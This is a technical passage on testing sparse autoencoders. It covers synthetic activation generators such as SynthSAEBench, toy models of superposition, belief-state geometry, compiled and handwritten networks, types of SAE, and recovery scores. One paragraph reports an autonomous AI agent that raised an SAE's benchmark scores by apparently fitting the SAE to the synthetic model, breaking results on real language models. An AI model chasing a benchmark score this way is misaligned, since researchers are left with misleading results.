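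To choose which features fire on one sample, the program draws a number *gᵢ* for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature fires if

$$g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A feature with a probability of 0.05 has a threshold of 1.645, because a standard normal number exceeds 1.645 five percent of the time. The thresholds set how often each feature fires. The correlations between the *gᵢ* set how often features fire together, so a researcher can change these correlations without changing any feature's own rate.

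A full table of correlations for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The program avoids it by building each *gᵢ* from a few shared random numbers and one private one:

$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} F_{ij}\,\epsilon_j + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i, \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_j F_{ij}^2$$

All features share the same *r* numbers ε*ⱼ* on one sample, and η*ᵢ* belongs to feature *i* alone. The loadings *Fᵢⱼ* are fixed random numbers with standard deviation *s*. Features with similar loadings rise and fall together. The choice of δ*ᵢ* keeps the variance of *gᵢ* at 1.

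The standard model has *r* = 25 and *s* = 0.1, which makes the correlations weak. About a quarter of the variance of each *gᵢ* comes from the shared numbers, and the correlation between two features' *g* values typically has a magnitude of about 0.05 (*s*²√*r*). At a correlation of +0.05, two features that each fire on 5 percent of samples fire together on about 0.31 percent of samples, versus 0.25 percent if they were independent.

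Neuroscientists use the same method to make artificial spike trains. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* thresholds a normally distributed number to determine whether a simulated neuron fires in a given millisecond. Thresholding weakens correlations, so the value of 0.05 above becomes a correlation of only about 0.01 between the firings. The procedure in *Differences in temporal processing speeds between the right and left auditory cortex* therefore starts from the desired correlation between spikes and solves for the correlation between the normal variables that produces it. SynthSAEBench instead draws the loadings at random, without solving for a desired firing correlation.

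*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes another recipe, which draws correlated normal numbers and converts them into firing probabilities with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Correlated probabilities make features fire together only if the program redraws them for every sample. If it draws them once, correlated features have similar firing rates but fire independently.

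### Strengths, parents and siblings

A feature that fires gets a strength

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$$

where ε*ᵢ* is a fresh standard normal number. In the standard model the means μ*ᵢ* fall from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and most of the standard deviations σ*ᵢ* are below 1. A feature is therefore close to a switch, either off or on at a strength near 4 or 5.

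Other generators make weak firings much more common. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a fixed minimum plus an exponentially distributed amount, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.5 plus the absolute value of a standard normal sample. In both, strengths near the minimum are the most likely. All of these choices are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, but they pose different problems for an SAE. A feature with a strength of 0.5 would be hard to detect in SynthSAEBench, where interference alone typically gives a reading of about 1.

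The program then works down the tree from the roots, setting a child's strength to zero wherever its parent's strength is zero. This gating would make children fire less often than intended, so the program has to sample them more often beforehand.

Suppose a parent should fire on 20 percent of samples and its child on 5 percent. The program divides the child's probability by the parent's and samples the child at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Gating then sets the child to zero whenever the parent does not fire, so the child fires on 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent, of samples. If the program sampled the child at 0.05 instead, gating would reduce its rate to 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent. The threshold is 0.842 for the parent and about 0.674 for the child. If *g* is 1.10 for the parent and 0.90 for the child, both features fire. If the parent's *g* is 0.30 instead, only the child passes its threshold, so the program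 sets the child to zero.

This calculation assumes that parent and child pass their thresholds independently. With a correlation of 0.05 between their *g* values, the child would fire on about 5.5 percent of samples. For a grandchild, the program divides only by the immediate parent's probability, since it has already corrected the parent's rate.

Siblings in the standard model exclude one another, as "poodle" and "husky" do for a single dog. If several pass their thresholds, the program keeps one at random and sets the others to zero. To make up for these losses, it raises each child's sampling probability by a further factor:

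$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{parent}}}\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}\right)$$

The sum runs over the child's siblings and equals the expected number of siblings competing with it when the parent fires. If the parent in the example has four children, each meant to fire on 5 percent of samples, the sum is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the sampling probability rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Each child then fires on 4.5 percent of samples, compared with 3.4 percent without the factor.

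Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the compensation approximate and find that it brings the rates much closer to their targets. Some targets can't be met, however, because mutually exclusive siblings can't fire more often in total than their parent. The standard model fills its trees level by level in order of frequency, so the last of its 128 roots has children ranked 637 to 640. Each of these four children has a target rate more than a quarter of the root's, which is impossible when only one can fire at a time. A researcher who needs the actual firing rates should measure them from the samples.

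Finally, the program scales each child's strength by its parent's, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "poodle":

$$f_{\text{child}} \leftarrow f_{\text{child}} \cdot \frac{f_{\text{parent}}}{\bar\mu_{\text{parent}}}$$

Here μ̄<sub>parent</sub> is the parent's average strength when it fires. If the parent averages 5.0 and has a strength of 6.0 on this sample, a child drawn at 4.5 ends up at 5.4.

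The tree affects when features fire and how strongly, but not their directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a child's direction is close to perpendicular to its parent's, as Park and colleagues' theory of hierarchical codes requires. When parent and child are equally strong, the cosine between the parent alone and the sum of the two is about 0.71, close to the 0.72 that *Displacement Geometry* measured in real models. But sibling directions in the generator have cosines near zero, compared with about −0.30 in those models.

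### Which settings come from a real network

The standard model has 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and the lowest features are three levels below the root, so each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The trees cover 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504, which are the rarest, belong to no tree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the model to layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, but only in number of dimensions and length of activation vectors.

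| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | same as Pythia-160m |
| Length of activation vectors | mean 28, standard deviation 5 | roughly matched to Pythia-160m, layer 10 |
| Number of features | 16,384 | compromise with sampling speed |
| Firing probabilities | 0.4 to 0.0005, exponent 0.5 | power law suggested by natural data, numbers guessed |
| Strengths | means from 5.0 to 4.0 | guess |
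| Correlation | *r* = 25, *s* = 0.1 | guess |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, 4 children per parent | guess |
| Overlap | about 0.15 | follows from features and dimensions |
| L0 | 34 | follows from firing probabilities and trees |

Matching the length of the vectors constrains the code only weakly and does not determine L0. Ignoring the bias, 34 features at a strength of 4.8 give a vector of length 28, and so do 136 features at a strength of 2.4.

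Sampling speed determined the number of features. On one GPU, the program draws about 300,000 samples a second with 16,384 features and 7,000 with a million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. About 25 of the 34 features active on an average sample are among the 4,096 most common. An SAE of this size mostly can't represent the other nine or so separately, and they act much like noise.

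The remaining settings were meant to make the benchmark challenging. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post about later work on the benchmark, describes the synthetic model as intentionally difficult for SAEs. The model can therefore help rank SAEs, but it doesn't show how hard real activations are. The post also warns about relying on a single configuration. An AI agent spent days improving an SAE's scores on the standard model, and one of its main changes then seemed to break SAEs trained on language models. The post suggests that the agent had partly fitted the SAE to this synthetic model, and proposes a suite of generators with varied properties.

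Changing a setting takes one line of code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates, strengths and tree depth separately, and their ranking of SAE types stayed mostly the same. Having to guess these settings is therefore less of a concern when comparing SAEs with each other, but just as much of a concern when comparing results with a real network's training curves.

### Sampling other codes

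The same program can sample from theories other than the linear one. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, describes modifiers, functions that change the list of strengths before the program adds up the directions. The tree is one modifier. Another could produce a circle by drawing a new angle θ whenever a chosen pair of perpendicular features fires and setting their strengths to cos θ and sin θ.

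Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a softer version of exclusion for the polytopes of the Minkowski form. The program would apply a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, instead of keeping only one sibling. The siblings' contribution would then be a weighted average of their directions, which would be the corners of the polytope.

Sampling from these codes is easier than scoring a method on them. A score that matches each latent to one true direction has no obvious meaning for a circle, where many directions are equally correct. Researchers have built separate generators and scores for mixtures of manifolds.

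### What sampled activations leave out

Besides the uncertain settings, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that the only geometry they model between features is random overlap. The limitation they consider most important is "unknown unknowns", meaning structure in real networks that nobody has thought to include. Researchers can't test the effect of such structure by varying a setting, as they can with tree depth.

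The standard model lacks the large constant offsets found in some language models, where a few coordinates are very large on almost every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* studies how such offsets affect SAEs, using a small generator with 100 features in 50 dimensions and a large constant added to one coordinate. The length of the generator's mean activation is 1 to 50 times the typical variation around that mean. The published lengths of the bias and activations in SynthSAEBench imply a ratio of about 0.4, so results from the standard model may not hold for layers with large offsets.

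The generator also has no noise term, so an activation vector consists only of the bias and features. Each sample is independent of the last, whereas neighbouring words in a text share a topic and many of the features that go with it.

Feeding artificial activations to a real network can reveal structure that the artificial ones lack. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built vectors from the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 and compared their behaviour with that of real activations. The simplest method chose latents at random, and a second matched how often they fire. The synthetic activations behaved most like real ones when the method also controlled the cosine similarities between latents that are active together. This suggests that independent random directions, like those in SynthSAEBench, leave out geometry that affects GPT-2's behaviour. The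 evidence is indirect because the latents may not be the network's true features.

Some standard SAE tests need text or a model, and sampled activations come with neither. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the generator to check whether common SAE scores follow an SAE's true quality. It could not include automated interpretation, in which a language model describes each latent from the texts that activate it, or RAVEL, a test that edits latents to change what a model outputs about an entity. It could still include tests based on probes by making up concepts from combinations of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both firing". Real concepts may be combinations too, since "the letter L" could cover separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter.

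Sampled activations can't show whether training would produce the code. SynthSAEBench gives every feature a direction of length 1, however rare the feature is. A trained network might give a rare feature no direction, or give common features more capacity. Shi and colleagues note that the distribution of features, the encoder and the training loss all affect which features are in superposition.

Sampled activations also cannot show whether a network would use the code, because no later layer takes the vectors as input. In a real model, a direction can account for much of the variance in the activations but hardly affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one such direction. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, trained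 to preserve the model's output and later activations, used two latents for the same cluster.

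## Networks whose structure is trained in or written by hand

Researchers train small networks on tasks with known structure to find out whether training would produce a code and whether a network would use it. They then examine the code that results. They can also write a network's weights by hand, which determines the whole computation but gives no evidence about training.

### Toy models of superposition

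Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to squeeze a list of *n* feature strengths into *m* numbers and then rebuild the list:

$$a = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}a + b)$$

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *dᵢ* of feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants. Each strength is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance *Iᵢ*:

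$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

The activation vector *a* is a weighted sum of directions by construction, so this network can't show whether training is more likely to produce the linear form than the alternatives. Training determines only which features get a direction and how the directions overlap.

Without the ReLU, the network gives the *m* most important features perpendicular directions and drops the others. With the ReLU, which features it keeps and how it arranges them depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept two of them. At a sparsity of 0.8, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 0.9, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

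The readout of a single feature explains these shapes:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|d_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

When only feature *j* is active, the readout of feature *i* should be zero. If the two features' directions have a negative dot product, the ReLU sets the interference to zero, which favours opposite pairs. Neighbours in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so the network also needs a negative constant *bᵢ* to cancel the interference.

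The smallest case is a layer that holds a single number, which Shi and colleagues analysed for on-off features. The layer stores one feature at +1 and another at −1, and the readout fails only when both are active. Here the features vary in strength, so the size of the error varies too. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, the layer holds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the readout returns 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.3 on each feature. The network can instead keep one feature and ignore the other.

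Whether sharing gives a lower loss than ignoring one feature depends on the probability *q* = 1 − *S* that each feature is active. When both are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6. Both are active with probability *q*², so the expected loss from sharing is *q*²/3 if the features are equally important. Ignoring one feature and always guessing its average gives an expected loss equal to that feature's variance, *q*/3 − *q*²/4. Sharing is therefore better when *q* is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when *q* is below 0.16.

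The best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other at these points. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and compared them with calculated losses of this kind. The trained networks also switched abruptly.

For larger networks, the team measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{|d_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

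Here *d̂ᵢ* is *dᵢ* scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has *Dᵢ* = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. Different shapes tended to occupy perpendicular subspaces, which limits how many features can interfere with one another.

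Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and uneven features do distort them. When one of five features was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature no longer had a direction. Training often stopped at a suboptimal arrangement, so the team trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

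A later study of the same model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), distinguishes three outcomes by the number of features the network represents. If it represents at most *m* features, their directions can be perpendicular. If it represents more than *m* but fewer than *n*, the directions overlap and the network still drops some features. In the third case it represents all *n* features, and generators such as SynthSAEBench imitate only this case.

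### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments used independent features. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together, the network represented the two features in each pair in perpendicular directions if it had room and side by side if it did not. As the features became more frequent, the network merged each pair into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

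Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on data with the correlations of real text. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The true features are the words, each present or absent.

Interference can help when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas". The sum over other features in the readout formula then carries part of the signal, and *dᵢ* can be shorter. If the inputs vary in only *m* directions, a network can rebuild them exactly with directions whose squared lengths add up to *m*. Separating the features with the ReLU takes directions of length about 1, whose squared lengths add up to about *n*. Weight decay, a training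 penalty on large weights, therefore favours the arrangement based on correlations.

In a small example, twelve features were correlated in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular to one another.

The months also formed a circle in a network that stored all 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. No two months had perpendicular directions, and a linear readout recovered the months with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. Yet each month in this network was a separate on-off feature with its own direction, and the circle came from how often the months occur together.

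The same network can use both arrangements. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a test for linear readout, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout. The readout of "Beatles" was almost zero when the word appeared alone, but its *R*² in real text was above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the readout in 81 percent of the held-out samples that contained the word.

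Prieto and colleagues contrast these circles with circles that a network needs for a calculation. They trained one network to add numbers on a cycle and another to judge the relative positions of 1,000 US cities. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so correlations between inputs could not produce a shape. The representations of the numbers still formed circles, and a probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an *R*² of 0.98.

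They then replaced everything outside these circles or coordinates, more than 90 percent of the dimensions, with its average. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 percent for addition and from 98 to 93 percent for the map. Removing the circles or coordinates instead reduced accuracy to 3 percent for addition and 22 percent for the map.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape formed by a set of features matches how often those features occur together. In a language model, this check may not show whether the shape comes from co-occurrence or from how the model uses the features. Months, for example, follow a cycle in text, and the model may also need to calculate with them.

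### Storing order by size

The networks of Elhage and Prieto had to store features as directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that doesn't dictate how the network represents what it stores. The network reads up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, one at a time, and then repeats them in order. Because it is recurrent, it must keep everything it has read in a single activation vector. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, repeating at least 95 percent of sequences without error.

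The team tested three codes by editing the vector at the end of the input. Under the simplest linear code, each position in the sequence has its own subspace. The team searched for these subspaces with a learned rotation, replaced the values in some of them with those from another sequence's vector, and checked whether the network's output sequence changed to match. In a variant of this code, each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace.

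The third was a magnitude code, in which every position uses the same directions but a different scale. To replace a symbol, they multiplied the difference between the new and old symbols' directions by the position's learned scale and added the result. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Code behind the edit | 64 units | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
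| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the magnitude edit works in the network with 64 units, but all three edits work in the one with 1,024, so success with the magnitude edit doesn't show that a large network uses a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales are flexible enough to imitate the linear code there. The case for a magnitude code in the small network depends on the failure of the two linear edits, but they could also have failed because the search method was faulty. To check the method, the team trained other 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. The same search found subspaces for pairs in those networks, with an accuracy of 0.95.

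The 64-unit network's mechanism also fits a magnitude code. Learned gates control how much of each new symbol enters the vector. In this network, all the gates close gradually, so later symbols enter at a smaller scale. In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates close sharply at different positions, so each symbol occupies its own dimensions.

The small network repeats the sequence by outputting the largest symbol, receiving it back as input and subtracting it, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues built a minimal version with a shrinking factor of 0.4. Each symbol is then larger than all later ones combined, because they add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, of its size. All five trained copies repeated sequences perfectly.

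A linear probe recovered 1 percent of sequences from the 64-unit network's vector, and a small nonlinear network recovered 4 percent. A probe that subtracted one symbol at a time recovered 97 percent.

Lack of space is a plausible cause of the magnitude code, which takes 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for each of 30 symbols at each of nine positions takes 270. But a magnitude code suits only tasks that read the symbols back in a fixed order, and the team did not test transformers. The result refutes the claim that networks learn only linear codes, but it doesn't show that language models use nonlinear ones.

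### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, derived the shape of a transformer's activations before training it. Their training data come from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, called its belief, and updates it after every symbol *x*:

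$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

The list η holds the current probabilities. The matrix *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> holds the chance of emitting *x* while moving from one state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each stage a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the cycle restarting with 0. If the next symbol is also 1, it must be the random bit, because a restart would have produced 0. The symbol after it must then be 0.

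If the second symbol is 0 instead, the observer is left with two equally likely stages. The next symbol is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but the observer's belief about the stage has changed. The theory predicts that a network represents these two cases differently, even though it is trained only to predict the next symbol, because they give different probabilities for later symbols.

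When a process has three hidden states, every belief about them is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The triangle resembles a single polytope in the Minkowski form. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal.

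A regression from 64 dimensions might fit many shapes, so the team ran controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs placed the other 80 percent almost as well. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

To test whether the activations hold more than the next-symbol prediction, another experiment used a different process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the correct beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The beliefs were spread over several layers and were no longer intact in the last one, which is used only to predict the next symbol, so examining that layer alone would have missed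 them.

In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) compared two geometries a network could use to represent its beliefs. They ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols, none of which revealed its parts. The belief about each process takes two numbers. A network could track the five beliefs separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or keep a probability for every combination of states, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

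During training, the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance fell to about 10. The joint code would have needed 135, more than the 120 the layers had. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why the networks learned the separate code. When the processes depended on one another, so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned the separate code first and added dimensions later.

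The separate code is a sum of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, which is the manifold form without superposition. The evidence for this is strong because the rival theories predicted very different numbers in advance, but it comes from small transformers on artificial processes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in large language models, after a check on a toy model with known beliefs. Prediction and intervention tests both supported the interpretation for only one group of SAE latents.

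### Hierarchies from percolation

Most of the settings for SynthSAEBench's hierarchy are guesses. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) takes its settings from percolation theory, the physics of clusters that form when sites on a grid fill at random. At the critical density in many dimensions, the theory fixes the cluster statistics. The number of clusters of size *s* falls as *s*<sup>−5/2</sup>, and each cluster is a fractal that branches like a tree.

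The program starts with separate points and joins two groups at a time until each cluster is complete. Each merger creates a larger group that contains the two smaller ones, much as a biological family contains genera. Each group gets a random value. The network receives a point's position in 100 dimensions and has to predict the sum of the values of all groups that contain the point, divided by the square root of the number of those groups. In a cluster of 200,000 points, a typical point belongs to about 560 nested groups.

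A network with three blocks of layers reached an *R*² of 0.94 on one such cluster, as good as copying the target of the nearest known point. Linear regression on the positions reached 0.51. On a dataset with many clusters, the network scored 0.88, copying the nearest point's target scored 0.86, and linear regression scored 0.39.

The training data contain only the totals, not the values of individual groups. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson fitted linear probes for the values at every fifth level of the hierarchy, down to level 200, leaving out groups of fewer than 150 points. Probes on the network's activations made smaller errors than probes on the raw positions. The raw positions serve as a baseline because points in the same group lie near one another, so position alone gives some information about the values. The network's advantage was smaller for groups that cover much of a cluster.

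The probes do not establish a hierarchical code. A linear readout for each level does not test whether refinements are perpendicular to their parents, as Park and colleagues' theory requires. Errors also showed no clear trend from layer to layer, and so no sign that the network adds up the groups level by level. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe the probing as correlational and call for interventions to test specific explanations.

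### Weights written by hand

In all these trained networks, researchers knew the task but had to infer the mechanism. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind released in 2023, produces transformers whose mechanism is fully known. It compiles programs written in a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which earlier positions to look at, and another averages a value over them. An attention layer can carry out both. The layers between attention layers carry out other operations, which change the value at a single position.

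For example, a program can compute what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0. Each position then selects itself and all earlier positions and averages their marks. On the input x, a, x, c, the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2.

Tracr gives every variable in the program its own coordinates in the activation vector. A variable with a few possible values gets one coordinate for each value, and a numerical variable gets a single coordinate that holds the number. For each operation in the program, Tracr then calculates weights that read the input coordinates, perform the operation and write the result to other coordinates.

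Because the structure of a compiled network is known, a researcher can check whether a method finds the right parts of the network and the right connections between them. But every feature in a compiled network lies along a coordinate axis, without superposition, so a method that only inspects single neurons could do well there and fail on a trained network. The Tracr team also used training to compress such networks into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share dimensions.

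InterpBench, a 2024 collection of transformers, combines known programs with ordinary training. It assigns each variable in a program to a component of a transformer. Training replaces a component's activation with the one from another input, makes the same swap in the program, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs. It also penalizes any change in the transformer's output when a component with no assigned variable is swapped. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. The component that holds each variable is known, but training determines how the component represents it.

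Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, compared trained and handwritten networks on a very small problem, deciding which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. In one handwritten network, four neurons detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative. In another, three neurons respond to mixtures of the coordinates. Bleher suppressed groups of neurons by shifting the input, so that the activations stayed within what the network can produce, and recorded which other neurons changed.

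The method recovered the design of the handwritten networks. In the four-neuron version, the strongest links joined the neuron for a quarter to the two neurons that detect its signs. In the handwritten networks, the method found at most 23 linked groups for any one quarter, none with more than three neurons. In trained networks of the same size, it found up to 365, some with five neurons.

Networks with random weights gave results of similar size, so the trained networks' results are not enough to conclude that training produced a more tangled code. For the architecture with four neurons in its first layer, five of twelve random cases had more linked groups than the trained network had for the same quarter. Bleher concludes that the size of the structure is not evidence that training produced it. Finding this problem required the comparison with random networks, because the handwritten networks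 could only confirm that the method finds a known design.

### Choosing a test object

Researchers who train a network on a known task know what it has to work out, but not how its activations encode it. A network that tracks a hidden process well must distinguish the beliefs, and one that plays a board game well must keep track of the pieces, but either could encode this information in several forms. Researchers therefore need competing predictions about the form, such as 10 dimensions against 242. InterpBench falls between the last two rows of the table because its builders fix the steps of the computation and leave the encoding to training.

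| Test object | What the builder fixes | What is left free | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled activations | The code, its directions and its statistics | Only the recovery method's answer | The method can recover this code |
| Network trained on a known task | The data, the task and the architecture | The code that training finds | Training can produce the predicted code, and with an intervention, that the network uses it |
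| Network with handwritten weights | The code and every step of the computation | Only the method's account of the network | The method can find a known mechanism |

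## Testing whether linear features are recovered

SynthSAEBench lets researchers compare an SAE's decoder directions with the true directions, and its latents' firings with the true firings. The outcome depends on which type of SAE they train and which score they use.

### How the types of SAE differ

Most types of SAE share the linear encoder and decoder described earlier, and differ in the rule that determines which latents fire. In an L1 SAE, every latent with a positive encoder value fires, and the penalty shrinks the values of even the latents that should fire. For a single feature of strength 2, a latent with exactly the right direction, and λ = 0.1, the loss (2 − *z*)² + 0.1*z* is lowest when the latent's value *z* is 1.95 rather than 2.

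A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps the *k* largest encoder values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, with an average of *k* per input, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero, leaving higher values unchanged. Its penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, and training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold.

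Suppose the encoder gives three latents the values 5, 3 and 1 on one input, and 4, 0.5 and 0.2 on another. An L1 SAE keeps all six. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps 5 and 3 on the first input and 4 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both inputs, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one. JumpReLU with every threshold at 2 keeps only 5, 3 and 4.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct the input several times, using more of its latents each time:

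$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big(\|a - \hat a_q\|^2 + \lambda S_q\big) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here *â<sub>q</sub>* is the reconstruction from the first *q* latents, and *S<sub>q</sub>* is their sparsity penalty. The auxiliary loss, with weight α, trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the error that the others leave. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso select latents by BatchTopK, so *S<sub>q</sub>* is zero, and their set *Q* is 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. Each of the first 128 latents contributes to all four reconstructions, while each of the last 2,048 contributes to only one, which pushes common, general features into the early latents.

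A matching pursuit SAE, the type that Costa and colleagues proposed, has no encoder weights. It picks latents one at a time, starting with the residual *r*₀ = *a*. At step *t* it finds the decoder direction *wⱼ* (of length 1) with the largest dot product with the residual, then subtracts that part:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; w_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{j_t}$$

The procedure adds the dot product to the value of latent *jₜ* and runs for *k* steps. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, an ordinary SAE missed the second feature in the activation vector (1.5, 0.87) and left a squared error of 0.75.

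Matching pursuit also picks the first direction, with a value of 1.5, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.87). The second direction now has the largest dot product with the residual, 0.75, so the second step adds that feature with a value of 0.75, and the squared error falls to 0.19. A third step returns to the first direction and raises its value to 1.875. Further steps bring the two values closer to the true strengths of 2 and 1.

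### Scoring the result

Explained variance measures reconstruction and needs no ground truth:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation vector.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE found the right directions. A matching algorithm pairs latents with true features, using each at most once, so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible. The MCC is the average over the pairs:

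$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, n)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{matched}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

for *L* latents and *n* features. Uniqueness uses free matching, in which each latent takes its most similar feature regardless of the others. It is the number of different features chosen, divided by the number of latents.

Take two latents and two features, with these cosines:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
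| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Free matching assigns both latents to feature 1, for an average of 0.925. One-to-one matching pairs latent 1 with feature 1 and latent 2 with feature 2, which lowers the average to (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775. The alternative pairing averages only 0.60. Uniqueness is one half because free matching assigns both latents to the same feature.

Free matching can also start from the features, as in Conjecture's 2022 experiment, which matched each true feature to its most similar latent. This also gives 0.775 in this example, but it can count the same latent several times. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and can be counted for both, although it represents neither properly.

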